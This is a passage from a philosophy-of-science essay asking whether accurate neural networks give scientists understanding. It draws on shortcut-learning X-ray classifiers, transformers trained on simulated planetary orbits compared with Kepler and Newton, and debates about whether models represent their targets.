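| Infected, positioned like most infected patients | Infected | Infected |
| Healthy, positioned like most healthy patients | Healthy | Healthy |
| Infected, positioned like most healthy patients | Infected | Healthy |

If researchers never see a patient like the one in the last row, the two networks always agree and have identical records of success. Data from more patients of the usual kinds would not help tell the networks apart. The researchers have to add signs of infection to an image without changing the patient's position, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require them to already know something about the disease or about hospitals.

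Oh and Jin say that no amount of validation can expose this clue, but researchers can also validate a network in a ward with a fixed procedure. Their example shows that researchers need some idea of what might be wrong before they know where to test.

Oh and Jin finally imagine a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every input and relies on no misleading clue. Another model could produce the same outputs by different steps. Both would be perfectly reliable, and scientists could have a perfectly faithful explanation of each, but only one of them might work as the phenomenon does. A scientist who happens to have that one will form a true belief about the phenomenon, but Oh and Jin say that she is right by luck, so her belief is not knowledge.

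She is like Kvanvig's reader of the one accurate book about the Comanche, and Kvanvig would presumably say that she still understands the phenomenon. So Oh and Jin's argument is more persuasive about what scientists can justifiably claim than about what they can understand.

Their perfect predictor would also be more informative than they suggest. They define the structure of a phenomenon as its "causal, mechanistic, or counterfactual organisation". If a network always correctly predicted the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and number of molecules, even when someone had deliberately changed one of these, a scientist could learn from it that halving the volume doubles the pressure. She could learn this whatever steps the network used, and it is a fact about the gas that answers a what-if question. She could not learn from the network's steps why the pressure doubles, so the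 argument works for mechanisms but not for every kind of counterfactual dependence.

Disease is harder to understand this way than gas, because an X-ray image is an *effect* of an infection. A doctor can alter the image to learn which images indicate infection, but this doesn't show what would make the patient better.

The appeal to luck also needs some care, because most scientific evidence could have occurred even if the theory it supports were false, and scientists still treat it as a reason to believe the theory. Suppose doctors can think of ten equally likely features that a network might be using, only one of which is a real sign of disease. They then test the network at new hospitals, where eight of the nine misleading features would have failed. If the network still does well, the chance that it is using the real sign rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Oh and Jin can point out that the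 list of ten features came from medical knowledge, not from the network. That is consistent with their conclusion, which is only that reliability and faithfulness are not enough on their own.

Developers could instead build such knowledge into a network by allowing only models whose parts correspond to known causes. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may correctly describe the phenomenon. But they say the developers assumed this structure rather than discovering it, and that the model may still carry out each step differently from the phenomenon itself.

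### A network trained on orbits

Planetary motion is a good test of these claims because physicists already know how it works. Kepler's ellipses allowed him to predict the planets' positions very accurately, and Newton later explained them by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also pick up Newton's law.

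Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. The transformer's predictions were very accurate, even for systems not in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a method that repeated each planet's last position.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a little more training on new tasks. They reasoned that a good theory lets scientists infer a great deal from a few observations. For example, a physicist who knows the force on a planet at one distance can work out that it would be a quarter as strong at twice that distance. In one test, the researchers gave the network the true forces at 1 per cent of the positions of the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

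In another test, the network had to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

This formula and two of the others do not contain r, so in them the force does not depend on a planet's distance from the sun. The formulas are evidence that the network does not apply a single inverse-square law to every system. They are weaker evidence that it calculates cosines, because a program that has to return a short formula will return a strange one if the network's answers fit no simple law.

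The comparison with Newton is slightly unfair in this test. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by including two true force values from each test system in the further training. Their method also recovered Newton's law from a simple program, but that program received the masses, positions and velocities directly, so it had an easier task than the network. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem because the researchers scaled the forces so that each planet's strongest force was 1, which removes the effect of its mass.

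They also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at about ten of them, though the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. In the printed example, the planet moves from about 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's distance from the sun, so the force should grow by about 11 per cent. Anyone who recognised the inverse-square pattern could have calculated all the missing values from a single known one. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although the test covered only five solar systems.

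An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict so well and still fail such tests. Networks trained on game records almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one of them further to output the positions of the pieces, it often got the board wrong, but the same moves would have been legal on the board it gave. It had recovered little more of the board than its original task required.

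### Ellipses or forces?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that a transformer can learn Newton's force if developers set it up differently. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a list of numbers that started out random, so neighbouring bins at first had no more in common than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, these lists only roughly reflected the order of the bins. They argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate forces. But the same network predicted the planets' positions very accurately, so it must have represented their locations somehow. Liu and colleagues allow that it might have stored the map in a form that their linear test would miss.

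They trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, without bins. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space, but adding random noise to the past positions during training made the predictions much more stable.

The researchers also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's laws require only two. If Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

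next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is 1, was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step ago and is now at (1, 0). With Δt = 0.2, the formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

Liu and colleagues then checked how accurately a linear formula could recover two kinds of quantity from each network's internal activity. A score of 1 means a perfect fit.

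| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that the network with two positions calculates forces, as Newton did, while the one with 100 positions fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues it, as Kepler did. The Keplerian network made better predictions. The pair resembles Oh and Jin's imaginary pair of models, except that neither network is perfect. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one that relied less on forces.

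However, Liu and colleagues used simpler simulations, in which the sun always has the same mass. In the original simulations, Vafa and colleagues varied it between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of our own sun. If the sun in the example above were twice as heavy, the planet would move to (0.940, 0.199) instead, but its two earlier positions would be the same. A network given only those two positions could not predict the next one correctly in both cases, so limiting a network to two positions would not have worked on the original data.

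Liu and colleagues also used a different test, which showed that they could read the force from a network's activity, but not that the network would use it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues had warned that such tests cannot show which of the available information a network uses.

Liu and colleagues knew that two positions would be enough because they knew Newton's laws, and they acknowledge that a researcher has to know what to look for inside a network. Their experiment therefore supports Oh and Jin's point about the knowledge that developers build into their models. An astronomer before Newton with both networks but no theory of forces would have had little reason to prefer the less accurate one.

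She could still have learned from the Keplerian network that a few numbers describing an ellipse determine a planet's whole path. She would then grasp a real connection among the planet's positions. By Räz and Beisbart's standard, this would give her some objectual understanding of orbits, although she could not say what would happen to them if the sun were heavier.

### Do networks represent what they predict?

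One common view is that a model must be sufficiently similar to something to represent it. The melanoma classifier seems to fail this test, because it works on arrays of numbers from images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and its calculations do not resemble anything in the skin. Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that similarity is unnecessary if people can interpret the model correctly. She borrows James Nguyen's example of a photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted. It looks less like him than an ordinary photograph does, but someone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it.

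Interpreting a classifier takes two steps. An explanation method must first translate the network's weights into features that people recognise, such as differences in pigment, and people must then connect these features with real moles. Sullivan accepts that they may not know how to do this second step for a particular model. It is harder than interpreting the photograph, because we already know how the photograph's colours were inverted. With the X-ray networks, people would have needed to know that the marker indicated a hospital and the cloudy patch an infection, which was what they had to find out. Sullivan also suggests that philosophers who reject this view of representation could ask instead whether a model's idealisations fail, though she leaves open what counts as failure.

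In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval doubts that generic networks, which developers apply with few assumptions about the subject, are scientific representations. He draws on an account by Khalifa and two colleagues, which says that to be entitled to reason from a model to the world, scientists must, among other things, interpret the model's parts using what they know about the subject. A chemist does this when she takes P in the ideal gas law to stand for pressure. People who use a deep network don't normally interpret its millions of weights this way, and simply read off the prediction. Kieval worries that calling the network a representation just because people draw conclusions from it would make the idea of representation trivial.

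Kieval thinks networks can do better if developers build what they know into the design. For example, the protein program AlphaFold2 includes a constraint that makes its estimated distances between amino acids fit the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 3 units from a second and the second is 4 units from a third, the first and third can be at most 7 units apart. Kieval argues that such choices give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think the trained network has learned real structure.

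Some constraints on a model are easier to justify than others. The triangle inequality is true of any three points in space, so it rules out impossible shapes but does not explain what makes a protein fold. Limiting a network to two past positions is a much more specific assumption about how planets move, and a researcher would need to know more to justify it.

### Evidence from outside the model

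Oh and Jin list possible sources of corroboration, including independent theories, evidence from systems whose structure scientists already know, and experiments on the phenomenon itself, but they do not say exactly what good corroboration consists of. For Deep Patient, Sullivan suggests further statistical models, clinical trials and studies that follow patients over time.

A second statistical model that used the same medical records might rely on the same misleading clues, so its agreement with Deep Patient would be weak evidence. Researchers could follow patients for years to find out whether sleep problems usually begin before schizophrenia, but even if they do, a third factor might cause both. A clinical trial comes closest to answering the what-if question. If doctors treated the sleep problems of a randomly chosen half of the patients, and clearly fewer of them than of the others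 developed schizophrenia, they would have good evidence that the treatment helps prevent the illness.

Scientists can also look for evidence in a different part of the subject, as Newton did when he compared the Moon with falling objects on the Earth. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple in a tree. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be 1/60², or 1/3,600, of the apple's. The apple accelerates at 9.8 m/s², so the prediction for the Moon is about 0.0027 m/s². The Moon's actual acceleration, calculated from the size of its orbit and its 27.3-day period, is also about 0.0027 m/s². An astronomer could not have found this evidence in a longer list of planetary positions, because it depends on how fast an apple falls.
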